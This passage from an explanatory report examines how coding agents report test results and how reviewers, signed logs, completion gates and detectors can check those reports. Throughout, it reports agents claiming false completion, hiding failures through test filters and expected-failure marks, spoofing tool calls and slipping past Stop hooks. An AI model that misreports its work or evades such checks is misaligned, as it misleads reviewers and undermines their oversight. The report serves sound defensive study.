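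A third command, `verify`, reruns every command in the document except the image entries and compares the new output with the recorded output, which makes it a good defence against invented output. Willison has seen agents edit the Markdown file directly instead of using Showboat, which can leave outputs that don't reflect what happened. If an agent changed "1 failed" to "0 failed" by hand, `verify` would expose the edit, provided the test still failed.

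`verify` can't detect a removed entry, though, because it only reruns the commands that are left. It is also awkward for test suites. Pytest ends its summary line with the time taken, which changes from run to run, so `verify` will usually report a difference even when the document is accurate. The agent could filter out the time, but then it is filtering test output again. Willison writes that he isn't entirely convinced by the design of `verify`.

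Finally, the document has a date at the top but no code version unless the agent adds one. Someone who runs `verify` a week later will test whatever code is in the folder by then.

### Results saved outside the agent's reach

The harness that launches the agent's commands can also save the results. It can give each run's file a new name, so that run 3 doesn't overwrite run 2, and store the files where the agent can't write. In the running example, this would preserve all three runs without relying on the agent's effort or honesty.

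There is good reason not to rely on a transcript that the agent can write to. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models got out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The reviewers found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The setting was very unusual, so the figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary coding tasks.

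An independent CI run goes further because another machine runs the tests on the code that the agent submitted. CI may therefore run D, but it has no record of runs 1 to 3. If E passes in CI on the first attempt, the CI result won't show that it was unreliable. A reviewer of this change would therefore want both the CI result and the saved history from the agent's session.

### Signed evidence of an agent's session

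Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose a signed record that would link a commit to the agent sessions behind it. They call it agentic process evidence, and it has four steps:

1. A collector logs each session while the agent works, including the prompts, the tool calls and their results. It can listen to events from the harness, read the harness's transcript, or sit between the agent and its tools.
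2. When the agent or a developer commits the code, the collector signs a statement that names the commit and contains a digest (a hash) of each log, so any later change to the log would be detectable.
3. A registry stores the logs and the statement.
4. Before a merge or deployment, a separate program fetches the statement and checks the signature, the commit and the digests. If anything is missing or doesn't match, it blocks the change.

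The log would contain run 2, including the output showing E's failure, even if the agent never mentioned the run. None of the three file formats would have preserved that failure on its own.

However, the reader would have to find it. The signed statement has fields for the model, the tools, the responsible person, the reviewers and the start and end times, but no dedicated field for test results or exit codes. Its result field records how the process ended, such as "COMPLETED". It can also include a prose summary, which the signature also covers. A hurried reader could see a valid signature above the sentence "all tests pass" and trust the sentence more than they should.

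Kainan and Hershman explain that a signature proves that a particular signer produced the statement and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the statement is true or that it includes every relevant fact. It also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the statement, so the checking program has to treat missing evidence as a failure. On GitHub, the check must fail rather than be skipped, because a skipped check wouldn't block the merge.

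Missing facts are the harder problem, because the collector records only the calls that reach it. Suppose the agent writes a script that runs pytest up to three times and prints only the last result. The log will contain one command with one passing result. The signature will be valid and the log will be complete, but E's failures will not appear. A reader could discover the retries only by reading the script.

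The design also depends on keeping the log store and the signing key away from the agent. If the agent could use the key, it could sign a log it had edited. Kainan and Hershman describe the system's components but report no results from using them, and their sample records are illustrations. The design is sensible, but there is no evidence yet of how well it works or how often the collector would miss something.

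### Matching a result to the submitted code

A genuine, complete and unaltered result can still be about the wrong code. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which production was reported as "deployed and healthy" just after the agent had pushed a fix. But the healthy result named an older commit, and later checks found that the new build hadn't started.

Comparing the commit named in the result with the commit the agent had just pushed would have caught this, and a program can do that more reliably than a reviewer.

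In another case, an agent told a user that a fix was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. The fix was on the branch, so the agent had some basis for saying this, but anyone who relied on the statement would have believed the merged code contained the fix.

Yang and colleagues found this type of error in 12 (3.5%) of the 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported. It is uncommon but hard to spot from the result, because a healthy result looks the same for the old version and the new one.

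An accurate report can also stop matching the code's commit identifier. Developers often tidy a branch before merging it, for instance by combining several commits into one, which gives the code a new identifier. Kainan and Hershman suggest tying the evidence to the commit that reaches the project's main branch, since the local history changes so often. For test results, this can overstate what the agent tested, because the merged version may also include other people's changes.

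Besides the commit identifier, Git computes a hash of the complete set of files, which stays the same if only the history or the commit message has changed. If the tested and merged versions have the same file hash, the test result still applies. Otherwise, the result is stale and the suite has to run again.

### Six fields that identify a run

A results file is easier to trust if it comes with the following details. The values are for run 3, with invented specifics.

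| Field | Run 3 | A mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | `9c07`, with a hash of all files | The result is from an older commit |
| Command | `pytest -m "not integration"`, in full | A filter removed tests or lines of output |
| Environment | Linux sandbox, Python 3.13, database running | Tests were skipped because something was missing |
| Exit code | 0, from pytest itself | Another program's success replaced the runner's failure |
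| Time | Started 14:02:11, finished 14:02:52 UTC | The file is left over from an earlier run |
| Producer | pytest wrote the file and the harness saved it | The agent could have edited the file |

JUnit XML from pytest includes the start time, the duration and the name of the machine. A project can add the other details as custom properties, and Testmo's sample file includes a commit and a link to the CI run. But the code that adds these properties to a pytest report is normally kept with the tests, where the agent can edit it. According to pytest's documentation, the function for adding properties to a whole suite also doesn't work with pytest-xdist, a plugin that runs tests in parallel.

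The harness can record these fields more reliably because it launched the command. It has the exact command text and the time, and it can hash the files before and after the run. If the hashes differ, something changed the files during the run, and the result may not apply to either version. But the harness receives only the exit code of the whole command, so it should run pytest directly and shorten the output afterwards.

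The producer field needs the most scepticism because it is only text, and an agent can type "GitHub Actions" there itself. A reviewer can better judge the producer by where the file came from. A file downloaded from the CI service's own page is good evidence that the service produced it, but a file in the agent's pull request could have come from the agent.

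## Getting agents to fill in the required fields

Many software projects already ask coding agents for evidence that they verified their work. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular GitHub repositories and found that 26.3% had a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions for agents. Of these instruction sets, 49.7% contain a rule about verifying work before declaring it done. Among the files with rules for pull request descriptions, 27.2% require a test plan or evidence of verification. The last two percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the rules by subject and its choices matched Zarzycki's own only 43–50% of the time.

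An agent may ignore such a rule, or it may write the required section and put something untrue in it.

### The delegation-contract experiment

Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, tested whether agents report more when told exactly what to report. A delegation contract is a document that sets out the task, what the agent may do, what it must hand back and how a reviewer will judge the result. Schmalbach built a small web service of about 600 lines, with 29 tests, and wrote ten tasks for it. There were two tasks of each kind: fixing failing tests, repairing a validation bug, adding missing tests, tidying code and correcting documentation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 64 runs under three conditions:

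- In 30 runs, the agent got an ordinary request of the kind a colleague might write in a bug report.
- In another 30, it got a contract with the same information about the task. The contract also listed the evidence required, including the commands run, the test results and any known limitations.
- In the last four, it got the contract and a template with fixed headings, two of which were new: residual risks and a checklist for the reviewer.

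| Share of reports that included | Ordinary request | Contract | Contract and template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files, with reasons | 7% | 93% | 100% |
| Commands run | 7% | 70% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Residual risks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reviewer checklist | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Three language models then reviewed each piece of work without knowing which condition it came from. They rated whether the evidence was sufficient on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 3.90 with an ordinary request to 4.73 with a contract. The score went up in 22 of the 30 matched pairs and down in none. Runs with the contract used 13% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and took 38% more time. All 64 runs passed the hidden checks, so the contract made no difference to correctness.

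So agents mostly report information when asked for it, but seldom volunteer it. Even so, nine of the 30 contract reports left out the commands, which the contract explicitly required, and six left out the limitations. A project that needs a field in every report therefore has to check each report for it.

The template may help get agents to list their commands, but four runs are too few to tell. If agents listed their commands 70% of the time with or without a template, all four reports would include them about 24% of the time by chance. The evidence is stronger for the residual risks and checklist sections, since none of the 60 reports written without the template had either section and all four written with it had both.

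The experiment has other limits. The reviewers and the AI assistant that ran the study and drafted the paper were all models from the same family as the agents. The tasks were also so easy that the agents had few problems to report, and an agent that has fixed every bug can fill in a "known limitations" section without admitting a failure. Schmalbach's results don't show whether agents would fill it in as readily and honestly in the running example, where they would have to report that C still fails and that D hasn't run since the code changed.

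### Filled in but wrong

Schmalbach checked whether a field was present, which is easier than checking whether it was true. One agent, working from an ordinary request, reported that all 29 tests now passed, "including the four auth tests that were previously failing", but only two had been failing. The code was correct, and two of the three reviewers noticed the error. A heading such as "Previously failing tests" wouldn't have prevented it, because the agent could have typed "4" there too.

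Gao studied this kind of error more directly by giving two models records of test runs, some of them incomplete, and asking for a verdict and the supporting facts. Of 128 responses, 122 were usable, and all 122 gave the right verdict. Grading only the verdicts would therefore have missed the 16 responses that misreported facts and another 11 that had the facts right but claimed more than the task allowed them to conclude.

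A model can also report the facts correctly but fail to give the correct verdict. In one condition of a different experiment by Gao, a Qwen3 model reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but gave the correct verdict in only 32 of those 40. In the other eight, it wrongly declined to judge. A correct entry in one field is therefore weak evidence that the field next to it is correct.

The *AgentSWE* audit mentioned earlier suggests first checking entries that claim completion. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If the nine had been spread at random over all 61 reports, they would all have fallen among those 40 only about 1.6% of the time.

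Part of this pattern is almost inevitable, because a report that admits failure makes fewer claims that a record could contradict. The audit also counted only contradictions, so a report that left something out would have passed. Still, a reviewer should check an entry such as "New exclusions: none" before one that admits a problem.

A good format could expose some of the nine errors. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program had produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Listing the code version beside the result would have revealed the mismatch. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four tasks on which the delivered version had become worse. A run history compiled by software would have contained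 both the correct scores and the four omitted tasks.

### Instructions to show evidence

In its guide to Claude Code, Anthropic recommends having the agent show evidence instead of asserting success. The evidence can be the test output, the command and what it returned, or a screenshot. Anthropic also gives sample rules for a CLAUDE.md file in its teaching material for engineers. Under these rules, the agent must run the build, the tests and a linter (a tool that checks code for likely errors and poor style) before reporting any task complete, and must paste the output. It must never skip or delete a failing test, and must "fix the code, not the test".

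Under these rules, the agent's report on the 420-test suite would have had to include the line `379 passed, 8 skipped, 30 deselected, 3 xfailed`, which is far more informative than "All tests pass". The sample also specifies a fixed command, `make test`. If that command runs the full suite, an agent that follows the rule can't add its own filter, so the 30 integration tests would run.

Two problems would remain. The rules don't mention expected-failure marks, so the agent could mark C as an expected failure and still comply with a reasonable reading of the rules. If E passed on a second attempt, the pasted output would show only the pass.

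The sample also requires the tests to be "all green", which can backfire when a test is out of date. In that situation, Claude Fable 5 got all 87 tests to pass by changing correct code to satisfy two outdated tests. A safer rule would let the agent finish with failing tests as long as it names them.

A published skill (a set of instructions that an agent loads when relevant) on verifying work before calling it complete is much stricter in tone. It forbids any claim of success without fresh evidence and treats a breach as lying. The agent must work out which command would prove the claim, run it in full, read all the output, including the exit code and the number of failures, and make the claim only if the output confirms it.

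The agent in the running example could do all of this and still write the same sentence, because run 3 was recent, returned 0 and had no failures. The skill's example of a good report is a test run with every test passing, followed by "All tests pass". The skill warns against partial verification, but it leaves the agent to decide whether a run without the integration tests is partial. It would be more useful against stale results, because it rules out relying on a pass from an earlier run.

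It also treats words such as "should" and "probably" as signs that the agent hasn't checked. That is sensible when the agent can run the check. But if there is no database, the agent should write that 26 tests couldn't run rather than just remove "probably" from a guess, which would make the report worse.

Neither Anthropic's advice nor the skill comes with a measurement of how much it helps, and the effect may change with a new model. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. Anthropic confirmed the leak. According to *Inside Claude Code*, an account of the leak from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the files contained false-claim rates for two versions of a model code-named Capybara. Version 8 made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared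 with 16.7% for an earlier version. The article doesn't explain how Anthropic measured these rates, so they aren't comparable with the earlier figures for unfaithful reports. But they suggest that a newer version can make false claims more often, so a project should recheck its agents' reports after each upgrade.

### Blocking completion until a check passes

An agent can disregard an instruction. A completion gate is a program that stops the agent from finishing until some condition holds. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) compared the two directly in a data storage study, *When the Consumer Is an Agent*. They asked agents to copy a file to another site within 30 seconds and confirm that it had arrived.

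With the ordinary prompt, agents missed the deadline or failed to copy the file in 23 of 56 trials, and they reported all 23 as complete. In another 56 trials, the prompt also gave the exact target, the condition and the deadline, and told the agent to keep checking until the copy succeeded or time ran out. This reduced failures to eight, but the agents still reported six of them as complete. The added instructions may also have made reports of failed trials a little more honest, though with only eight failures the difference could be chance.

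Checking the result didn't always prevent false reports either. In the main experiment, agents made 21 false completion reports while the service was running normally, 20 of them after checking in some way. In six cases the agent found nothing at the destination and reported success anyway.

Orzechowski and colleagues then had a separate program monitor the storage service and accept a completion report only once the file had arrived. If it hadn't, the program waited or sent the agent back to try again. Of 112 trials with this check, half of them with an artificial delay, 109 ended with an accepted report and three were marked as unverified. Later observations contradicted none of the 109. The check added 5–17% to the cost for the two models whose charges were recorded.

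The gate guarantees only what it checks, which here was the file's size, not its contents. A gate for code has the same weakness if it checks only that the test command succeeded.

A Stop hook in Claude Code can serve as such a gate. A hook is a script that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work, and a Stop hook can run the tests and block the agent from finishing until they pass. If a Stop hook had run the full suite at the end of the running example, D would have run, because the filter in the agent's own command would not have affected the hook's command. If D still failed, the hook would have blocked the agent from finishing.

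But the agent could then have marked D as an expected failure too, and the hook would have let it finish. Anthropic recommends a second hook that blocks edits to test files while the agent is fixing a bug. The project's settings file needs the same protection, since adding a filter there would change which tests the first hook runs.

Flaky tests can also pass the hook's check. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code overrides a Stop hook that has blocked the agent eight times in a row. If E were the only problem left and it failed 60% of the time, it would have about a 98% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. The agent could pass the check without changing anything, so the hook should save the result of every attempt. If all eight fail, the agent's turn ends anyway, and its report should state that the check never passed.

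For honest reporting, it is better to stop the agent from finishing when information is missing than when tests fail. The script could require a status for each of the 420 tests and a reason for each new exclusion, but let the agent finish even though C and D still fail. The agent would then have less to gain from hiding those failures.

Asking for specific information is probably also better than telling the agent to take another look. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of making agents check their work, using seven models. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, gates that rejected the agent's attempt to finish raised the share of tasks solved by 2.1–6.0 percentage points and cost 1.60–1.76 times as much as no gate. Having a separate, cheaper model review the work raised the share by 5.9–9.5 points at 1.13–1.25 times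 the cost. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of reports. In one case, a request to recheck led Kimi-K2.7-Code to test a deployment by pushing sample content to the live branches. It left the content there and failed a task that it had passed without the request.

### Letting software fill in and check the fields

A short script can fill in most of the facts in a test report without an agent. Once the harness has saved the results of every run, the script can compare the tests in the first and last runs by name and list the new exclusions. An agent that types these numbers can be at most as accurate as the script.

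A script can use the same files to check numbers in the agent's prose. To check the claim that four tests had been failing, it only has to count the failures in the first results file, which shows two. Claims like "The login fix works on mobile" are harder to check because they have no matching field in any results file, so a checker has to understand both the sentence and the record of the session.

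Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check agents' reports, using the language model GPT-6 Astra. It receives the full report and the session record up to that point, but nothing later, when a user might have complained. It picks out the claims that can be checked against the record and compares each one with the evidence. Its instructions draw on the researchers' catalogue of common errors, such as misread results, evidence from the wrong version and overstated success. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the relevant excerpts and a reason.

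The researchers compared it with a simpler baseline, in which they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both against human labels for 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

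Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that raised an alarm. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The gap in recall matters most here, since the simple question missed about 40% of the unfaithful claims while FaithDetector missed 13%.

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this, but the baseline found nothing clearly wrong with the agent's summary. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, although the file had been missing before and creating it is a normal effect of the command. The agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

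These are strong results, but the human labels came from the same research team, and the reports came from the same collection of public sessions the team had used to develop its catalogue. The detector may do less well on other companies' code. It also judges the claims a report makes, so it reveals little about omissions. If the agent had written only "379 tests passed", FaithDetector would probably have labelled the claim faithful. A script that accounts for all 420 tests would reveal the omission.

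Yang and colleagues suggest running such a check before the user sees the report, so that the agent can correct it. They also warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. An agent could pass the check by writing "some tests may not have run, and results could vary", which is true but useless. They propose comparing three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. A good scoring method would rank the accurate report first. In one of their cases, an agent wrongly listed a chart button among seven places where it had added a tooltip. The right correction removes only the button from the list.

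### A full report on the 420-test suite

The example report below combines the full-suite count, the list of exclusions, the run history and the attached results files. Everything in it is invented, including the agent's reasons.

| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | I fixed A and B. C still fails, D has not run since I changed the code, and E is unreliable. | Agent |
| Full suite | 420 tests at base commit `4be1`, none added or removed since | Software |
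| Final run | Run 3 on `9c07`: 379 passed, 0 failed, 8 skipped, 3 expected failures, 30 deselected | Software |
| Command | `pytest -m "not integration"`, exit code 0 | Software |
| New exclusions | 31 tests. C failed in run 1 and is now an expected failure. D failed in run 1 and is now deselected. Another 29 integration tests (25 passed and 4 skipped in run 1) are now deselected. | Software |
| Reasons for new exclusions | C: I could not find the cause. Integration tests: I left them out to shorten the runs. | Agent |
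| Permission | The user did not approve either exclusion. | Agent |
| Older exclusions | 8 Windows-only tests skipped, 2 known bugs marked as expected failures | Software |
| Passed after failing on the same code | E failed in run 2 and passed in run 3. It also failed in run 1, on the base commit. | Software |
| Explanation for E | Unknown. I have not run it again. | Agent |
| CI | No result yet | Software |
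| Attached | Results files and full output for runs 1–3, saved by the harness | Software |

Software fills in eight of the 12 rows and can check parts of the other four. For example, the results files show that tests A and B now pass. If the agent claims that the user approved an exclusion, it should quote the message so a script can confirm that the user sent it. No script can confirm that the agent looked properly for the cause of test C's failure, so a reviewer who doubts it will have to read the session or ask.

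Having to give reasons may also change what the agent does. Most of the integration tests ran without trouble in run 1, so an agent that has to explain why it left them out could instead rerun them before finishing and report the results.

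## How human and automated reviewers use test evidence

The report on the 420-test suite now contains the facts a reviewer needs to question the agent's change, but it may still make no difference to what happens next. Take test D, which was failing when the agent filtered it out. Four things have to happen before that fact does any good:

1. The evidence is present. The report lists D as a new exclusion and gives its earlier failure.
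2. Somebody opens it. A person or a model reads that entry.
3. The reader understands it. D has no result on the new code, so it may or may not still fail.
4. It changes the decision. The reviewer runs D or withholds approval, and wouldn't have done so otherwise.

A good report format handles only the first step. Research on reviewers covers the other three, usually one or two at a time. Some of this research records what reviewers did, and some what they said they would do.

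Test evidence can change a reviewer's decision without improving it. To find out whether the evidence helped, researchers have to measure both false acceptances (approving faulty code) and false rejections (turning down correct code), because a reviewer can avoid false acceptances by rejecting everything.

### Pull requests that nobody reviews

*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which most agent-written pull requests received no review, and other agents often reviewed the rest. In another study it cites, people merged without an explicit review about 80% of AI-co-authored pull requests from contributors who didn't own the code.

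These figures come from repository records, which show only formal reviews. The developer who set the task may have read every line in an editor before merging. Even so, that developer is often the only person who reads a careful note to "the reviewer". For such changes, an automatic check that blocks the merge will be more effective than a better-written report.

### What reviewers say would convince them

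*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each person answered the same questions about human-authored and AI-authored changes.

| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
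| Approves mainly because of an explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Blocks approval if part of the change can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

In the first and fourth rows, respondents said they look at tests more often when an AI wrote the code but accept them less often as the reason to approve. Rahman and colleagues point out that a test can be useful for investigating a change without being enough to justify it. An agent may have written the test itself, with the same misunderstanding that is in the code. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

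Only 15.0% of respondents said they would trust AI output on difficult logic if the tests pass. If that is accurate, "All tests pass" should persuade few reviewers. But Estes and colleagues cite other research in which developers who use agents described resorting to shortcuts such as trusting passing tests.

The survey records only opinions about the fourth step. Asking people to compare human and AI authors also invites them to report a difference, although about half gave the same main reason for approval in both cases. In an experiment cited by Rahman's team, Singh and colleagues told 385 developers that a proposed code revision came from a person or from an AI, and found no statistically supported effect on whether the developers accepted it. Reviewers may believe they are stricter with AI than they really are. A single revision is also much simpler than a whole pull request, so the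 two results don't contradict each other.

The last row of the table matters for honest reporting because an agent that discloses that D hasn't run creates the kind of uncertainty that 43.9% of respondents would block a change over. An agent that says nothing avoids this problem unless D later fails in production. The report can make reviewers less likely to block the change by giving the command that runs D. A reviewer can run it in a minute or so, and 28.7% of respondents said they would ask for specific evidence instead of blocking.

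### What developers look at

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using the coding agent in the Cursor editor on 33 open issues, and categorized the developers' actions from session recordings. When a response included code changes, the developers followed the agent's work live 95% of the time. They then reviewed the diff after 67% of these responses and the agent's written explanation after 31%. In a questionnaire afterwards, the developers ranked detailed explanations of code changes as the least important feature.

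In 21 of the 33 issues, the developers also ran tests or examined logs by hand. One developer noticed that a test command was taking unusually long and concluded that the tests were failing, based on experience with the project that no report format would have supplied.

In the running example, someone who reads only the diff can discover just one of the three problems, the new expected-failure mark on C. The diff doesn't show the filter that removed D, which was in a command, or E's failure, which isn't in any file. A developer who watched the session live could have seen E fail in run 2, but a colleague who opens the pull request the next morning can't, so the colleague needs the run history more.

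These observations concern the second step and date from early 2025, when the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most participants were new to Cursor, and all knew a researcher was watching. They were also working with the agent rather than reviewing a finished pull request.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) studied conditions closer to ordinary review. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reading four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a language model. Participants spent longer on the labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, hardly changed.

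Participants who read for longer didn't necessarily read better, and the researchers didn't score how many of the faults planted in the files each participant found. They also supplied no tests, so the experiment doesn't show how people read test results. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a patch appeared to be machine-generated. This fits the survey answers about inspecting tests.

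### Comparing sources

The best evidence that links opening the details of an agent's work to understanding and judging that work comes from office tasks. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge whether an agent had completed tasks such as screening CVs or sorting customer reviews. In half of the 46 sessions, participants could see the prompt, a list of the agent's progress and the final output. In the other half, they also had a diagram of the agent's steps and could open each step to see its inputs and outputs.

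With the diagram, participants answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57% without it. They also judged the result correctly in 15 of 23 sessions, compared with 7 of 23. What they did with the material seems to have mattered as much as having it:

| How the participant checked | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the diagram | 0 of 2 |
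| Looked at both separately | 4 of 8 |
| Compared sources, with no diagram available | 6 of 10 |
| Looked at both and compared sources | 11 of 13 |

Comparing sources meant, for example, checking the output against the prompt, or rerunning one step and comparing its result with the final output. A reviewer of test evidence can likewise check the number in a summary against the results file, or the total in the results file against the base count. A reviewer who reads both documents without comparing them may find each plausible and miss a discrepancy between them.

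The table is weaker evidence than it looks because participants chose how to check, and careful people may both compare sources and notice errors for other reasons. The gap between 4 of 8 and 11 of 13 could also easily be due to chance. Every task contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have scored perfectly, and the experiment measures only false acceptances, not false rejections.

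The diagram helped most when something was missing. In one task, the agent should have written results to three sheets, but the diagram had branches to only two. All five participants with the diagram judged the task correctly, compared with four of six without it. The diagram helped less when the steps were right but the content was wrong. In another task, the agent had accepted a fictional place as a European location, and three of six participants with the diagram judged the task correctly, compared with two of six without it. A list of excluded tests probably has the same strength and weakness. It shows that D is missing, but it doesn't reveal that a test ran without checking anything.

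### Giving test results to model reviewers

Experiments with automated reviewers can isolate the fourth step, because the same model can judge the same code with and without the evidence. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports such an experiment with six models and 1,036 short Python and Java programs, 424 labelled "correct" and 612 labelled "buggy". The models judged whether each program met a written requirement. In one condition, they also received the results of running the requirement's own examples on the program, with the returned value, the expected value and whether they matched.

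The results made little difference. False rejections fell by 1.5 percentage points, from about 16%, and false acceptances fell by 0.5 points, from 0.8%. Some programs labelled correct had real defects. After Farrag corrected the labels, the fall in false rejections was only 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from no effect.

This is partly because the evidence added little to what the models already had. The examples were printed in the requirement, and a capable model can often work out what a ten-line function returns by reading it. The models also caught nearly all the buggy programs without the evidence, so they had little room to improve. When they rejected a supposedly correct program, the reason was often an input the examples didn't cover, such as a very large integer or non-English text.

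Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, got a very different result with whole patches to real projects. They collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues in ten Python repositories. Official tests that the agent hadn't seen showed that 101 of the patches were defective, most often because something was missing. One patch was supposed to make Django reject any value except true or false in a certain kind of query. The agent added a sensible-looking check and a test for it, but the check let the number 1 through because Python treats 1 as equal to true.

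Six models, most of them much smaller than the agent's model, then reviewed the patches. In the first condition, they received organised but unchecked notes on the changed code, the requirements and possible gaps; in another, they received the results of the official tests. The table covers the 122 patches that Guo and colleagues had set aside for the final comparison. It shows the share of defective patches ("caught") and the share of acceptable patches that each model rejected.

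| Reviewer | Caught, with notes | False rejections, with notes | Caught, with test results | False rejections, with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

When given only the notes, Llama rejected acceptable patches slightly more often than defective ones. The notes made the reviewers suspicious but didn't help them distinguish defective patches from acceptable ones. When given the official results, two models made no mistakes.

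That improvement is so large because the official tests also defined which patches counted as correct, so the evidence contained the answer. Guo's team therefore calls it an upper bound. It shows that most models will understand a decisive result and follow it if they have one. Even with this evidence, Qwen-2.5 72B rejected nearly half of the acceptable patches. In a further comparison, the smaller models sometimes rejected a correct patch on the grounds that the official tests had failed, although the evidence they were given showed a pass. The researchers recommend that a program act directly on a clear result, rather than have a small model read it again.

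An agent's test report falls somewhere between these two experiments. A run of 379 tests tells a reviewer much more than a few examples copied from the requirement, because nobody can work out the result of a large suite by reading the diff. But it doesn't settle whether the change is correct. Neither the 1.5-point effect nor the perfect scores should be expected from attaching such a report. (The model reviewers in the delegation-contract experiment can't fill the gap, since every change they saw was correct and better evidence could raise only their ratings.)

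Guo's team also tried evaluating patches without the official tests. A model wrote a new test for each issue, and the system kept the test only if the original code failed it. Of the patches that failed such a test, 82% were defective, but only 30% of those that passed were acceptable, barely more than the 26% of all patches that were acceptable. Passing one new test is therefore very weak evidence that a patch is acceptable. The complete system caught 76% of the defective patches but also rejected 66% of the acceptable ones.

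An unsupported statement that all tests passed may have no effect on reviewers. Farrag cites work by Zhan and colleagues in which telling two model judges that all tests had passed had no significant effect on their judgements. It is reasonable to disregard a claim made without evidence, but this also means that an honest agent gains nothing by making it.

Letting the reviewer run code doesn't guarantee better evidence either. Farrag had OpenAI's Codex agent review 300 programs with permission to run them. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the submitted program with its own corrected version and ran only that, so those runs didn't test the submitted program. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. An automated reviewer that reports a test result should therefore state which version of the code it tested,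 just as a coding agent should.

### When the evidence itself is wrong

Noticing that a plausible result shouldn't count is harder than following a true one, which is all Guo's reviewers had to do. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tests this in computer networking, where agents change router settings and a model checks the collected readings before the system declares the job complete.

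Researchers took six sound evidence files and made four altered versions of each. One version contained an outdated snapshot. Another attributed its output to a command that wasn't on the agreed list. A third included a reading that a later one contradicted, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw output from the device. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every file three times. Both accepted all six sound files and all 24 altered ones. A rule-based checker accepted the six sound files and rejected all 24 altered ones.

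Each alteration has a counterpart in software testing. The agent could present the 25 integration passes from run 1 as current, or give results from a filtered command in place of results from the full suite. It could cite a pass that a later run contradicts, or write a table itself and describe it as the runner's output.

The checker's perfect score is less impressive because the researchers wrote its rules for exactly these four defects, and it would probably miss a fifth kind. The models were also small and were tested on router settings, so stronger models might do better on test logs. The results still support using programs for fixed comparisons, such as matching commits, and models for questions that nobody can reduce to a rule, such as whether the agent's reason for excluding D makes sense.

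The agent's wording may also influence an automated reviewer. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) examined how models judge generated code, code repairs and tests when the prompt contains irrelevant cues, such as signs of authority or extra length. Accuracy rose when a cue pointed to the right answer and fell sharply when it pointed to the wrong one, particularly on hard cases. The models included two small Qwen models, and larger models may be less affected. A confident work report is plausibly such a cue. A project could guard against this by giving the reviewing model the diff and test data first, and the agent's report only after the model has reached a provisional verdict.

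### What reviewers need to know about each check

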